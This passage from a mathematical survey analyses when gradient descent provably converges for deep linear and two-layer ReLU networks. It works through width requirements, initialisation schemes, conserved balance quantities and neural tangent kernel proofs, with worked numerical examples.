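The induction now becomes shorter. Unchanged stretches of the network contribute a factor of exactly 1 where the Gaussian proof had √L. If every layer moves by at most R/√m, a partial product changes by at most

(1 + R/√m)^L − 1 ≤ exp(LR/√m) − 1.

R is proportional to 1/L, so LR does not depend on the depth. A network with ten times as many layers multiplies together ten times as many small changes, but each is ten times smaller. The proof requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.1, which holds when m is at least about 110·(LR)².

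Their theorem requires

m ≥ C·r̃·κ²·(d_out·(1 + ‖Φ‖²) + log(r/δ)) and m ≥ d.

The quantity r̃ is the stable rank of the data, the sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. It is at most r and often much smaller. For the two inputs with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, the rank is 2 but the stable rank is only 1.11. L and one power of κ are gone because the partial products now nearly preserve all lengths, including lengths in the directions where the data are weakest.

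The step size can be up to d_out/(2L·λ_max). At that value, each step multiplies the loss gap by at most 1 − 1/(4κ), so the number of steps is again of order κ·log(1/ε).

### Following the path of linear regression

If P stays close to its starting value, the outputs of a wide linear network should move almost as they would in linear regression with a rescaled step size. In *Convergence Analysis and Trajectory Comparison of Gradient Descent*, Zhao and Xu (2024) prove that, with suitable random starting weights and enough width, gradient descent on a network of any depth closely follows the path it would take on that convex regression problem and avoids the bad saddle points.

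Polyak's momentum speeds up linear regression by adding to each step a multiple β of the previous step. On a quadratic loss, this reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ. Wang, Lin and Abernethy (2020), in *A Modular Analysis of Provable Acceleration via Polyak's Momentum*, point out that this speedup does not automatically carry over to deep linear networks, because their loss is still nonconvex.

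The induction is difficult because it needs a guarantee at every step to limit how far the weights have moved, while the classical results on momentum describe only the long-run speed. Wang and colleagues first prove a bound for quadratic losses that holds at each step. They then treat the change in the kernel as a small disturbance and use the network's width to control it.

Their result for momentum covers orthogonal starting weights and gives the faster rate. The required width still does not depend on L, but it contains κ⁵ instead of κ². For data with κ = 100, momentum reduces the number of steps by roughly a factor of 10, while the extra κ³ increases the required width by a factor of a million. That would not be worthwhile in practice, and nothing suggests that momentum needs the extra neurons.

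### The experiment and the theorems' numbers

Hu and colleagues also tested orthogonal starts in their experiment with networks of up to 700 layers. The 16 inputs and the target map, which had 10 outputs, had standard normal entries. With orthogonal weights, networks began to train at roughly the same width at all depths, instead of needing a width that grew in proportion to the depth, as they did with Gaussian weights. In a second set of runs, with widths from 50 to 1,200, orthogonal networks trained quickly even when they were narrow.

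The result agrees with the theorems in shape, but the numbers are very far apart. For random data of this kind, κ is about 1.6 and ‖Φ‖² is about 42, which gives the following requirements at depth 100.

| Width for 100 layers | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the theorem, with C = 1 | about 2.7 million | about 14,000 |
| Widest network in the main comparison | 1,000 | 1,000 |

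The boundary between trainable and untrainable networks fell within the tested range, so some width no greater than 1,000 was enough at depth 100. The true threshold for Gaussian weights is probably much lower, since a signal keeps most of its length through 100 layers of width 100.

Setting C = 1 also understates the width the proof needs. For orthogonal weights, the proof's condition is m ≥ 110·(LR)², which gives a width of about 12 million for these data. Most of this comes from the conservative limit on how far the weights move and the requirement that no partial product change by more than 10%.

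The orthogonal theorem also requires m ≥ d, and d is 1,024 here, so it covers none of the networks in the main comparison. A first layer narrower than the input can't preserve the length of every input, but the data occupy only 16 directions, and a random projection to a few hundred dimensions nearly preserves lengths within them. The condition m ≥ d is therefore probably stronger than necessary when r is much smaller than d.

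### Linear residual networks

The identity matrix also preserves lengths, and it is the natural starting point for a residual network. Zou, Long and Gu (2020), in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, study networks of the form

f(x) = B(I + W_L)⋯(I + W₁)Ax.

The matrix A maps the input to m hidden neurons and B maps the last hidden layer to the output. Both stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only the corrections W₁, …, W_L, which all start at zero.

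The depth drops out for much the same reason as with orthogonal weights. If every correction stays below 0.5/L in size, a product of up to L layers stretches vectors by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and never shrinks them by more than half. The remaining question is whether such small corrections are enough to fit the data. Zou and colleagues show that they are if

σ_min(A)²·σ_min(B)²/(‖A‖·‖B‖) ≥ C·√(λ_max·(initial loss gap))/λ_min,

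where σ_min is the smallest singular value. The left side measures how strongly a correction in a hidden layer affects the output, and the right side grows with the error that training has to remove.

With standard normal entries in A and B, all their singular values are of order √m, so the left side is of order m. The starting outputs are large and the initial loss is of order m·d_out·r·λ_max, up to a logarithm. The right side is therefore of order κ·√(m·d_out·r). Widening the network increases both sides, but the left side grows faster, and the condition holds once m is of order d_out·r·κ². The full statement is

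m ≥ C·max{d_out·r·κ²·log(n/δ), d + d_out + log(1/δ)},

on the assumption that the labels are not much larger than the inputs. The number of steps is again of order κ·log(1/ε). Here n does appear, but only inside a logarithm.

| | Gaussian | Orthogonal | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | all | all | hidden layers only |
| Main term of the width | L·r·κ³·d_out | r̃·κ²·d_out | r·κ²·d_out |
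| Example: L = 50, r = 100, κ = 10, d_out = 10 | 50 million | at most 100,000 | 100,000 |

The example leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of Φ. The width required for the residual network is smaller than in Du and Hu's theorem by a factor of order κL. Zou and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why residual networks do well in practice. But the orthogonal theorem gives the same reduction without skip connections, so the advantage seems to come from starting with layers that preserve lengths.

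They tested this on 1,000 random 10-dimensional inputs, whose labels were the negated inputs plus noise. Residual networks trained about equally well at all depths tested, up to 20 layers at width 40 and 100 layers at width 200. Standard networks with Gaussian weights did worse as depth increased. The theorem requires a width of at least about 200 for these data, even ignoring its constant and logarithm, so the networks of width 40 again trained better than the theorem guarantees.

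#### When more width does not help

The choice of A and B matters. Suppose A copies the d inputs into the first d neurons and B takes the output from those neurons. Then the other neurons are always zero, and a network of any width behaves like one of width d. In the experiment above, such networks got stuck at both width 40 and width 200. The target was close to minus the identity, so fitting it required reversing signs, which training failed to do, as with Shamir's single weights that start near 1.

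To fix this, B can read from d_out neurons that A does not write to, so that the output starts at zero. Multiplying B by a large number then increases the effect of each correction without increasing the initial loss, so the condition for convergence holds at a width of only d + d_out. The large factor replaces the extra width needed elsewhere. It also makes training lazier. Multiplying the output map by 100 while keeping the initial error the same makes the value computed in Chizat and colleagues' test 100 times smaller.

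#### Training on small batches

Training usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of b examples rather than from all n. Zou and colleagues prove convergence for this method too, but the required width grows by a factor of (n/b)², with further logarithms. With 1,000 examples and batches of 10, this factor is 10,000. Random batches make the length of the weights' path uncertain, and the proof uses the extra width to keep the weights close to their starting values even when the path is unusually long. In these guarantees, the required width is therefore independent of the number of examples only when every step uses all the data.

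### Two layers without staying near the start

All the proofs so far keep the weights close to their starting values, but this is unnecessary with two layers. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, use mean-field scaling, which lets the weights move substantially. They find a lower bound on the kernel that holds wherever the weights move.

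The idea is easiest to see with one input and one output. Each neuron has an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂. Let p be the average of w₁² over the neurons, q the average of w₂², and s the average of w₁w₂, which is the map the network computes. Gradient flow keeps both p − q and pq − s² constant. In suitable units of time and for a single example x = 1, the kernel is p + q, and

(p + q)² = (p − q)² + 4(pq − s²) + 4s².

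The first two terms on the right never change and the last is never negative, so the kernel can't fall below √((p − q)² + 4(pq − s²)).

For a single neuron, pq always equals s². The bound is zero at the start (1, −1), from which the network w₂w₁ converges to the saddle. Adding a second neuron at (1, 0) gives p = 1, q = 0.5 and s = −0.5, which raises the bound to about 1.12. The error then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−1.12t) for any target.

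For general inputs and outputs, Zhang and Peyré show that Gaussian weights satisfy a bound of this kind with high probability once the width is proportional to d + d_out. If all the outgoing weights or all the incoming weights start at zero, a width proportional to the smaller of d and d_out is enough. Unlike Du and Hu's width for L = 2, the required width contains no power of κ and does not depend on the size of Φ.

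The result also covers gradient descent with finite steps, which conserve these quantities only approximately. The step size must then be very small, because its upper limit shrinks exponentially with the square root of the initial loss gap. Training from a poor start could therefore take far more steps than the κ·log(1/ε) for wide networks.

Zhang and Peyré extend the argument to deep linear residual networks whose layers are small two-layer networks. Each layer has its own conserved quantities, but these do not prevent the product of many layers from shrinking some directions almost to zero. They therefore assume that the layers' corrections stay bounded throughout training, which the conserved quantities alone do not guarantee.

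## Linear networks no wider than their inputs and outputs

Guarantees also exist for linear networks whose hidden layers are no wider than their inputs and outputs. They rely on carefully chosen starting weights rather than extra width, and some hold only for certain targets.

Most of these theorems assume whitened data, meaning that a linear change of coordinates has made the inputs equally large in every direction, so κ = 1. Up to a constant, the loss is then

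½‖W_L⋯W₁ − Φ‖_F²,

where Φ is the best linear map, here also called the target. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

### Starting every layer at the identity

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, study networks of d × d matrices that all start at the identity. If the target is symmetric, the layers stay equal to one another and share the target's eigenvectors, so training splits into d separate problems. For each eigenvalue σ of the target, every layer has a matching eigenvalue z, which starts at 1 and changes at each step by

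ηz^(L−1)(σ − z^L).

This is the finite-step version of the earlier equation for a chain of equal weights. If σ is positive, z moves steadily from 1 to σ^(1/L) and stays well away from zero. For example, with L = 10 and σ = 0.5, z only has to fall to 0.933. Gradient descent therefore reaches the global minimum for every symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, if the network is deep enough for the spread of those eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue is γ < 1, the proof shows that on the order of (1 + ‖Φ‖²)/γ² steps are enough at the largest allowed step size, up to logarithmic factors.

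If σ is negative and L is even, z^L can't equal σ, so the loss stays at or above σ²/2 for any step size. If L is odd and the steps are small, z gets stuck at zero. This is the matrix version of Shamir's chain of weights that all start at 1. Bartlett and colleagues show that penalising the layers' distance from the identity doesn't help.

Gradient descent fails even though good solutions exist near the start. In two dimensions, minus the identity is a half-turn, which is the product of ten 18-degree rotations, each fairly close to the identity. Gradient descent can't reach these rotations because it keeps every layer symmetric, and they are not symmetric. A small random perturbation breaks the symmetry, but training remains very slow if the start is close enough to the identity.

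Bartlett and colleagues also prove convergence for some nonsymmetric targets, including rotations of less than 90 degrees, but only for a modified algorithm. After each gradient step, this algorithm projects the product of the layers onto a set of suitable maps and then redistributes it evenly among the layers.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Ordinary gradient flow also preserves a kind of balance between layers. Let E = W_L⋯W₁ − Φ be the error. Layer i changes at speed

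dWᵢ/dt = −(W_L⋯Wᵢ₊₁)ᵀ E (Wᵢ₋₁⋯W₁)ᵀ.

Multiplying this on the right by Wᵢᵀ gives −(W_L⋯Wᵢ₊₁)ᵀ E (Wᵢ⋯W₁)ᵀ. Multiplying the speed of layer i + 1 on the left by Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ gives the same matrix. Adding the transposes to both sides shows that WᵢWᵢᵀ and Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ change at the same speed, so their difference

Dᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ − WᵢWᵢᵀ

stays constant. This short derivation appears in Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*. It works for any differentiable loss, with E replaced by the gradient of the loss with respect to the product.

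The two terms are Gram matrices for the neurons of hidden layer i. One contains the inner products of their outgoing weights, and the other contains the inner products of their incoming weights. Each diagonal entry of the difference is the squared length of a neuron's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights, and it never changes. For a network with two layers of one weight each, the conserved difference is w₂² − w₁², as in the first section.

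Gradient descent with finite steps conserves Dᵢ only approximately. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, calculate the change for two-layer networks with one input and one output. If the network's error is e, a step of size η multiplies each neuron's difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e². With η = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the difference shrinks by 0.25%. Proofs for finite steps have to bound the total of these changes over training.

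### Balanced weights and a small initial loss

The weights are balanced if every Dᵢ is zero. All the layers then have the same nonzero singular values, which are the L-th roots of the nonzero singular values of the product W = W_L⋯W₁. No layer can lose rank unless the product does, so it's enough to keep the product from losing rank.

The theorem in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, by Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen, Noah Golowich and Wei Hu, allows hidden layers as narrow as the smaller of the input dimension d and the output dimension d_out. For images with 784 pixels and 10 classes, a width of 10 is enough. A narrower layer would limit the rank of the product of the weight matrices, so the network might be unable to represent the best linear map.

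For balanced weights, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is at least σ_min(W)^(2−2/L), where σ_min is again the smallest singular value. To keep this away from zero, the theorem requires

‖W(0) − Φ‖_F ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c

for some c > 0, which Arora and colleagues call the deficiency margin. The closest rank-deficient matrix to Φ is at distance σ_min(Φ), so the condition means that the initial loss is below the loss of every rank-deficient map. Since the loss never rises, W stays in the same ball around Φ, and σ_min(W) stays at or above c. Under gradient flow, the loss then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2c^(2−2/L)·t). The weights don't have to stay near their starting values.

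For finite steps, the theorem requires only approximate balance. At the largest step size it allows, the number of steps needed to reduce the loss from ℓ₀ to ε is

6,144·L³·(‖Φ‖_F/c)^(6−4/L)·log(ℓ₀/ε).

For a ten-layer network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and a target whose singular values are all equal, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss only after more than a trillion steps if c is half their common value. If the data are whitened and the network is sufficiently wide, Du and Hu's theorem guarantees the same reduction in 80 steps.

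### Why the start has to meet both conditions

When the weights are unbalanced, gradient descent can overshoot. For example, suppose two weights have a target product of 1 and start at w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.0075. Their product is 0.75, so the loss is already small and the deficiency margin is large. With a step size of 0.1, the product jumps to 251 after one step and to about −93,000 after two, and it keeps growing. A smaller step size would fix this example, but Arora and colleagues show that for any fixed step size, gradient descent diverges from some unbalanced starting point. The finite steps cause this problem. Under gradient flow, the large weight makes the kernel w₁² + w₂² large, which speeds up convergence.

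Without the deficiency margin, even perfectly balanced weights can get stuck. Bartlett and colleagues showed that training from the identity, which is a balanced start, fails when the target is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue and the depth is even. For example, two weights that start at (1, 1) with target −1 have an initial loss of 2. The loss at the saddle (0, 0) is 0.5, so the start doesn't satisfy the deficiency margin.

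Neither condition is necessary in every case. For one-dimensional data with target 0.1, starting at the identity gives no deficiency margin, since the distance to the target is 0.9. A deep enough network still trains because the target is positive. Conversely, the new theorem covers any target within a Frobenius distance of 0.5 from the identity, symmetric or not, whereas the corresponding distance in Bartlett and colleagues' proof is at most 0.037.

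The margin is a severe restriction when the network has several outputs. If the weights start close to zero, the distance to the target is about ‖Φ‖_F, which is larger than σ_min(Φ) whenever Φ has two or more nonzero singular values. The network must therefore start fairly close to the target, which is hard to arrange without knowing the target.

With one output, a small random start satisfies the margin condition about half the time, when the initial map points roughly towards the target rather than away from it. To make the layers balanced too, Arora and colleagues draw the product of the weight matrices at random and then split it, giving each layer the L-th root of the product's singular value. Gradient descent then converges with any chosen probability below ½, if the input dimension is large enough and the start small enough.

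They tested this on a regression task with 128 inputs, one output and 2,565 examples, using hidden layers of width 32. With independent Gaussian weights, networks of three and eight layers trained quickly only for a limited range of standard deviations, which was narrower for the deeper network. Some runs did not converge within a million steps. With balanced weights, both networks trained quickly at almost every standard deviation. Balance seems to help far more in practice than the theorem's trillion steps suggest.

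### A deliberately unbalanced start

Wu and colleagues remove the restriction on the target with what they call the zero-asymmetric start, which sets the last layer to zero and every other layer to the identity. This start satisfies neither of the conditions above, because the product starts at zero and so has no deficiency margin, and the last two layers are unbalanced, with a conserved difference of −I.

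This imbalance is what makes the proof work. Under gradient flow,

W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L

throughout training, while all the earlier layers stay balanced. Let V be the product of the first L − 1 layers. In VVᵀ, the balance conditions allow W₁W₁ᵀ to be replaced by W₂ᵀW₂, and so on up the network, which leaves

VVᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^(L−1).

Every eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 1, so the signal reaching the last layer never vanishes in any direction. The last layer alone then makes the loss fall at least as fast as exp(−2t), for any target and any depth.

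With two weights and a target of −1, training starts at (1, 0). Since w₁² − w₂² stays at 1, w₁ can't fall below 1, but w₂ can become negative. The weights end near (1.27, −0.79) and never come close to the saddle at the origin, which attracts weights that start at (1, 1).

With a finite step size, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε in O(L³·log(1/ε)) steps, with a constant that grows as the sixth power of ‖Φ‖_F. For ten layers, 10 inputs and the target −I, the bound is about 3.5 billion steps for a thousandfold reduction in the loss. The experiments suggest that the number of steps grows much more slowly with depth. With the step size tuned at each depth, the number of steps grew roughly as √L for the target −I and as L for random Gaussian targets.

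The hidden layers must be at least as wide as the input, because the first L − 1 layers must preserve every input direction. For 784 pixels and 10 classes, the width must be at least 784, compared with only 10 for balanced weights. Zou and colleagues allow a similar width, d + d_out, but keep the input and output maps fixed, while Wu and colleagues train every layer.

### How much imbalance is enough for two layers

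Zhang and Peyré give a more general condition for two-layer networks with mean-field scaling. Each neuron has d incoming weights u and d_out outgoing weights v, which together form a vector w = (u, v). The matrix Σ is the average of wwᵀ over the neurons. They call Σ the covariance of the weights, although they don't subtract the mean.

The block Σᵤ of this matrix averages uuᵀ, and Σᵥ averages vvᵀ. The block S averages vuᵀ, which is the map the network computes. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to S, gradient flow gives

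dS/dt = −(GΣᵤ + ΣᵥG).

The loss therefore keeps falling at a linear rate if the smallest eigenvalues of Σᵤ and Σᵥ have a sum that stays above zero.

To find such a bound, let J be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each input and −1 for each output. Let a₊ be the largest number for which Σ − a₊J has no negative eigenvalues, and let a₋ be the largest for which Σ + a₋J has none. The support gap is g = a₊ + a₋.

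Gradient flow changes Σ into TΣTᵀ, where T is an invertible matrix that satisfies TJTᵀ = J. It therefore changes Σ − aJ into T(Σ − aJ)Tᵀ, which has negative eigenvalues only if Σ − aJ had them at the start, so a₊ and a₋ never change. The input block of Σ − a₊J is Σᵤ − a₊I, so every eigenvalue of Σᵤ stays at or above a₊. Similarly, the eigenvalues of Σᵥ stay at or above a₋.

The resulting theorem is

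loss gap at time t ≤ exp(−2μgt) × initial loss gap,

where μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the data's Gram matrix for the squared loss. (Time here runs m times faster than in ordinary gradient flow, so that networks of different widths are comparable.) The theorem also covers other smooth losses for which the squared gradient with respect to S is at least 2μ times the loss gap. It holds for any target as long as g is positive.

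The conserved difference D₁ determines g, because −D₁/m has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JΣ. Balanced weights have D₁ = 0 and therefore g = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The two-layer zero-asymmetric initialization, scaled so that Σᵤ = I and Σᵥ = 0, has g = 1. For whitened data, this gives the rate exp(−2t), which Wu and colleagues also found.

#### One input and one output

With one input and one output, Σ contains just p, q and s, the averages of u², v² and uv from the previous section. The support gap equals that section's lower bound on the kernel p + q:

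g = √((p − q)² + 4(pq − s²)).

Suppose the network starts at s = −3 with p = q = √10 ≈ 3.16, and the target is 3. Then p − q = 0 and pq − s² = 1, so g = 2. During training, p² − s² stays at 1, so p falls from 3.16 to 1 as s rises from −3 to 0, then returns to 3.16 as s reaches the target. The kernel p + q therefore drops from 6.3 to exactly 2 at s = 0, which equals g, so the bound can't be improved in general.

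#### Imbalance in the wrong directions

Some imbalance is not always enough. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with a target that copies the second input to the second output. One hidden neuron has an incoming weight of √2 from the first input, the other has an outgoing weight of √2 to the first output, and all other weights are zero. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 1, 0, 1, 0.

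The network computes the zero map, so its loss is ½. Every weight connected to the second input or the second output is zero, and the gradient is zero, so training never changes the weights. The neurons are unbalanced, since JΣ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the imbalance misses one input direction and one output direction, so the support gap g is 0. The gap is positive only if the incoming weights cover every input direction or the outgoing weights cover every output direction.

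When the gap is positive but small, the guaranteed training time can also be far longer than the actual time. In a similar example from Zhang and Peyré, the relevant input and output directions start with variance δ instead of zero, so g = 2δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the network learns half of the target in about 7 units of time, because its kernel grows exponentially as the network leaves the saddle. The theorem guarantees this much progress only after about 350,000 units.

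#### Finite width and finite steps

In practice, a network draws its neurons at random, so its covariance only approximates that of the distribution. Let ρ be the rank of the distribution's covariance. For Gaussian weights, a width of

m ≥ C·(ρ + log(2/δ))/ε²

preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the support gap with probability 1 − δ. Only the rank matters because every neuron lies in the same ρ-dimensional space. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, ρ is 794 if all the weights are random, but only 10 if the incoming weights start at zero. Doubling the variance of the outgoing weights then keeps the guaranteed rate the same.

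If all the weights are random, the gap can vanish when the width is much smaller. With one output and at most d/16 neurons, the gap vanishes with probability close to 1 when d is large. Zhang and Peyré leave open whether such networks still train.

The step size is the weakest part of the result. For Σ = I, whitened data and an initial loss gap of 10, the theorem allows steps of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², so a thousandfold reduction takes about 3 trillion steps. This seems to be a limitation of the proof. For networks with one input and one output, without the mean-field scaling, Beneventano and Woodworth prove a linear rate for much larger steps after an initial phase of bounded length. Their result allows any step size below 0.447 when the weights start at (2, 0) and the target is 1. But larger steps reduce the imbalance more, which can slow convergence, so the largest allowed step isn't necessarily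 the fastest.

### What remains conditional for deep residual networks

In Zhang and Peyré's extension to residual networks, layer i multiplies its input by I + Sᵢ/L, where Sᵢ is the map of a small two-layer network. Let ḡ be the layers' average support gap, which gradient flow conserves, and suppose that every layer starts with a positive definite covariance and no Sᵢ ever stretches a vector by more than a factor B < L. The loss gap then shrinks at least as fast as

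exp(−2μḡ(1 − B/L)^(2L−2)·t).

For large L, the factor containing B is about exp(−2B), so the rate does not vanish as the network gets deeper. But it falls quickly as B grows, to 14% of 2μḡ at B = 1 and 0.25% at B = 3.

Zhang and Peyré show that the bound B can fail even when every support gap is positive. Their example has one input, one output and target −1. Every layer starts with p = q = 1 and s = 0, so each has a support gap of 2. The layers stay identical, and the network computes (1 + s/L)^L. For L ≥ 2, s falls towards −L, the output goes to zero and the loss approaches ½. A solution exists, since one layer could multiply by −1 and the others by 1, but identical layers can't reach it. The support gap keeps each layer able to learn, but the layer's gradient is multiplied by the product of the other layers, which goes to zero.

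## A two-layer ReLU network: how the number of examples enters the width

For deep linear networks, the required width depends on the rank of the data and not on the number of examples n. For a two-layer ReLU network, the theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the failure probability and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at infinite width. Because λ₀ tends to shrink as n grows, the required width often grows faster than n⁶.

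### The kernel of a ReLU network

The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₖφ(wₖ·x),

where the sum runs over the m neurons and φ is the ReLU. As before, all inputs have length 1, each output weight aₖ stays fixed at +1 or −1, and gradient descent changes only the weight vectors wₖ, which start with standard normal entries.

A neuron is on for an input x if wₖ·x is positive, and off otherwise. The gradient of f(x) with respect to wₖ is aₖx/√m if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. Taking inner products of these gradients gives the kernel

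Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs).

The signs drop out because aₖ² = 1.

At infinite width, the fraction becomes a probability. Each input is on the positive side of exactly half of all random directions. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the two halves overlap in a share (π − θ)/(2π) of the directions. The infinite-width kernel H therefore has the entries

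Hᵢⱼ = cos θᵢⱼ·(π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π),

which is the closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Every diagonal entry is ½, because a neuron is on for half of all inputs.

### Two inputs at an angle

With two inputs, H has 1/2 on the diagonal and h = cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π) off it, so its eigenvalues are 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h. At 60 degrees, cos θ is 1/2 and the overlap, (π − θ)/(2π), is 1/3, so h = 1/6. The eigenvalues are then 2/3 and 1/3, and λ₀ is the smaller one, 1/3.

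The next table compares this with a single linear layer, whose kernel has eigenvalues 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ.

| Angle between the inputs | λ₀ for the ReLU network | Condition number, ReLU | Smallest eigenvalue, linear | Condition number, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 30° | 0.14 | 6.2 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 28 | 0.015 | 131 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 349 | 0.00015 | 13,100 |

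For small angles, λ₀ is about θ/(2π), while the linear eigenvalue is about θ²/2. The ReLU helps because a fraction θ/π of the neurons is active for exactly one of the two inputs, and gradient descent can use those neurons to pull the two outputs apart. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) reports the same effect in experiments with ReLU networks of various depths, where the kernel always had a smaller condition number than the data's Gram matrix. The effect also grows with depth. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, derive the two-input kernel for a network with L hidden layers in which every layer trains. When the kernel is rescaled so that its diagonal is 1, its smallest eigenvalue is about Lθ/(2π).

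Even so, the required width scales as 1/λ₀⁴, which makes it very sensitive to the angle. Moving two inputs from 10 degrees apart to 1 degree apart multiplies the required width by about 22,000.

### When λ₀ is positive

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Their proof treats the gradient for each input xᵢ as a function of a neuron's weights w. Up to a constant factor, this function equals xᵢ on one side of the plane w·xᵢ = 0 and zero on the other. If H had a zero eigenvalue, some linear combination of these n functions, with coefficients not all zero, would vanish for almost every w. Inputs that are not parallel have different planes, so near a point that lies only on the plane of xᵢ, only the i-th function jumps, and its coefficient must be zero. This holds for every i, which contradicts the assumption that some coefficient is nonzero.

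"Parallel" includes opposite inputs here. A single opposite pair is harmless, since its off-diagonal entry is zero and λ₀ is ½. Several pairs can be a problem because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, which makes f(x) − f(−x) a linear function of x. The network therefore can't fit arbitrary labels on three opposite pairs in a plane, however wide it is. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* avoids this by appending a constant 1 to every input before scaling it to length 1, so that distinct inputs are never parallel or opposite.

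The argument with the planes shows only that λ₀ is positive. It gives no lower bound, so the width in the theorem still depends on λ₀, an unknown property of the data.

### The proof, step by step

#### The kernel at the start

At finite width, each entry of K is an average over m independent neurons, so it differs from the entry of H by about 1/√m. Across all n² entries, these differences can shift the eigenvalues by about n/√m. To keep the smallest eigenvalue of K above ¾λ₀, the width must be of order n²/λ₀² times log(n/δ). This is much less than the final requirement, so most of the width is needed to control what happens during training.

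#### How far each neuron moves

Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2 up to some time t. The error equation then gives ‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λ₀t/2)‖e(0)‖. The gradient for one neuron is a sum of at most n terms, each of size |eᵢ|/√m, so the neuron moves at a speed of at most √n‖e‖/√m. Adding up the speeds over time gives a total distance of at most

2√n‖e(0)‖/(√m·λ₀).

(A later version of the paper leaves out the factor of 2, which does not change the order.)

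The initial error also depends on n. Each starting output has a mean square of ½ and the labels are bounded, so the mean of ‖e(0)‖² is of order n. By Markov's inequality, ‖e(0)‖² is at most 1/δ times its mean, and so at most of order n/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each neuron therefore moves by at most about n/(λ₀√(mδ)).

The total distance the first layer moves does not shrink as the network gets wider. Each of the layer's m neurons moves a distance of order 1/√m, so the sum of the squared distances is of an order that does not depend on m.

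#### How many neurons switch

The derivative of the ReLU is either 0 or 1, so a neuron's contribution to K stays the same as its weights change, unless the neuron switches between on and off for some input. If no neuron switched, K would be constant and the network would be an ordinary linear model in its first-layer weights. Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang had already observed in 2018 that few neurons switch in a wide network. The width they required grew as the target loss fell, so their result did not guarantee that any finite network would reach zero loss. The width in Du and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the target loss.

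A neuron can change between active and inactive on input xᵢ only if its weight vector wₖ crosses the plane w·xᵢ = 0. The vector's starting distance from that plane is |wₖ·xᵢ|, the absolute value of a standard normal variable. This distance is below R with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. So if no weight vector moves farther than R, at most a fraction of about 0.8R of the neurons can change on any one input.

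An entry of K changes only through neurons that turn on or off for at least one of its two inputs, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. The change in each eigenvalue is at most the sum of the changes in all n² entries. By Markov's inequality again, this sum is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The eigenvalues stay above λ₀/2 if the sum is at most λ₀/4, so the proof takes R of order δλ₀/n².

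#### Closing the argument

The bounds on the movement and on K depend on each other, but by the argument from the first section, both hold throughout training if the bound on the movement is smaller than R. The condition is

2√n‖e(0)‖/(√m·λ₀) < c·δλ₀/n²,

where c is a constant. Squaring it and solving for m gives n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ₀⁴δ²), up to a constant, and the bound on ‖e(0)‖² supplies the remaining factors.

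| Source of the factor | n | 1/λ₀ | 1/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up changes in all n² kernel entries | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding up n errors in each neuron's gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the initial error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Time the errors take to decay | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Power in the required width | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Four of the six powers of n come from bounding the effect of ReLU units switching on or off, which is also the loosest step in the proof. If every entry of an n × n symmetric matrix changes by at most ε, its eigenvalues change by at most nε, but the proof sums the changes over all entries and gets n²ε. Du and colleagues expected a finer analysis to lower the required width, and *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (He, 2022) lists a later result with width of order n⁴ for the same setting.

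The factor of 1/δ³ in the required width comes from Markov's inequality. Reducing the failure probability δ from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the required width by a thousand, while in the linear theorem δ appears only inside a logarithm.

### What the constants amount to

The proof's constants are explicit, so we can work out a small case. For two inputs with inner product 0.8, λ₀ is 0.18. With labels 1 and −1, the mean of ‖e(0)‖² is 3, and allowing each use of Markov's inequality a 10% chance of failure gives a bound of 30. Each neuron can then move by at most 85/√m, but the proof's bound on the kernel requires that no neuron move farther than 0.0007. The proof therefore needs a width of at least 14 billion, although two neurons with opposite output signs are enough to fit any labels on these two inputs.

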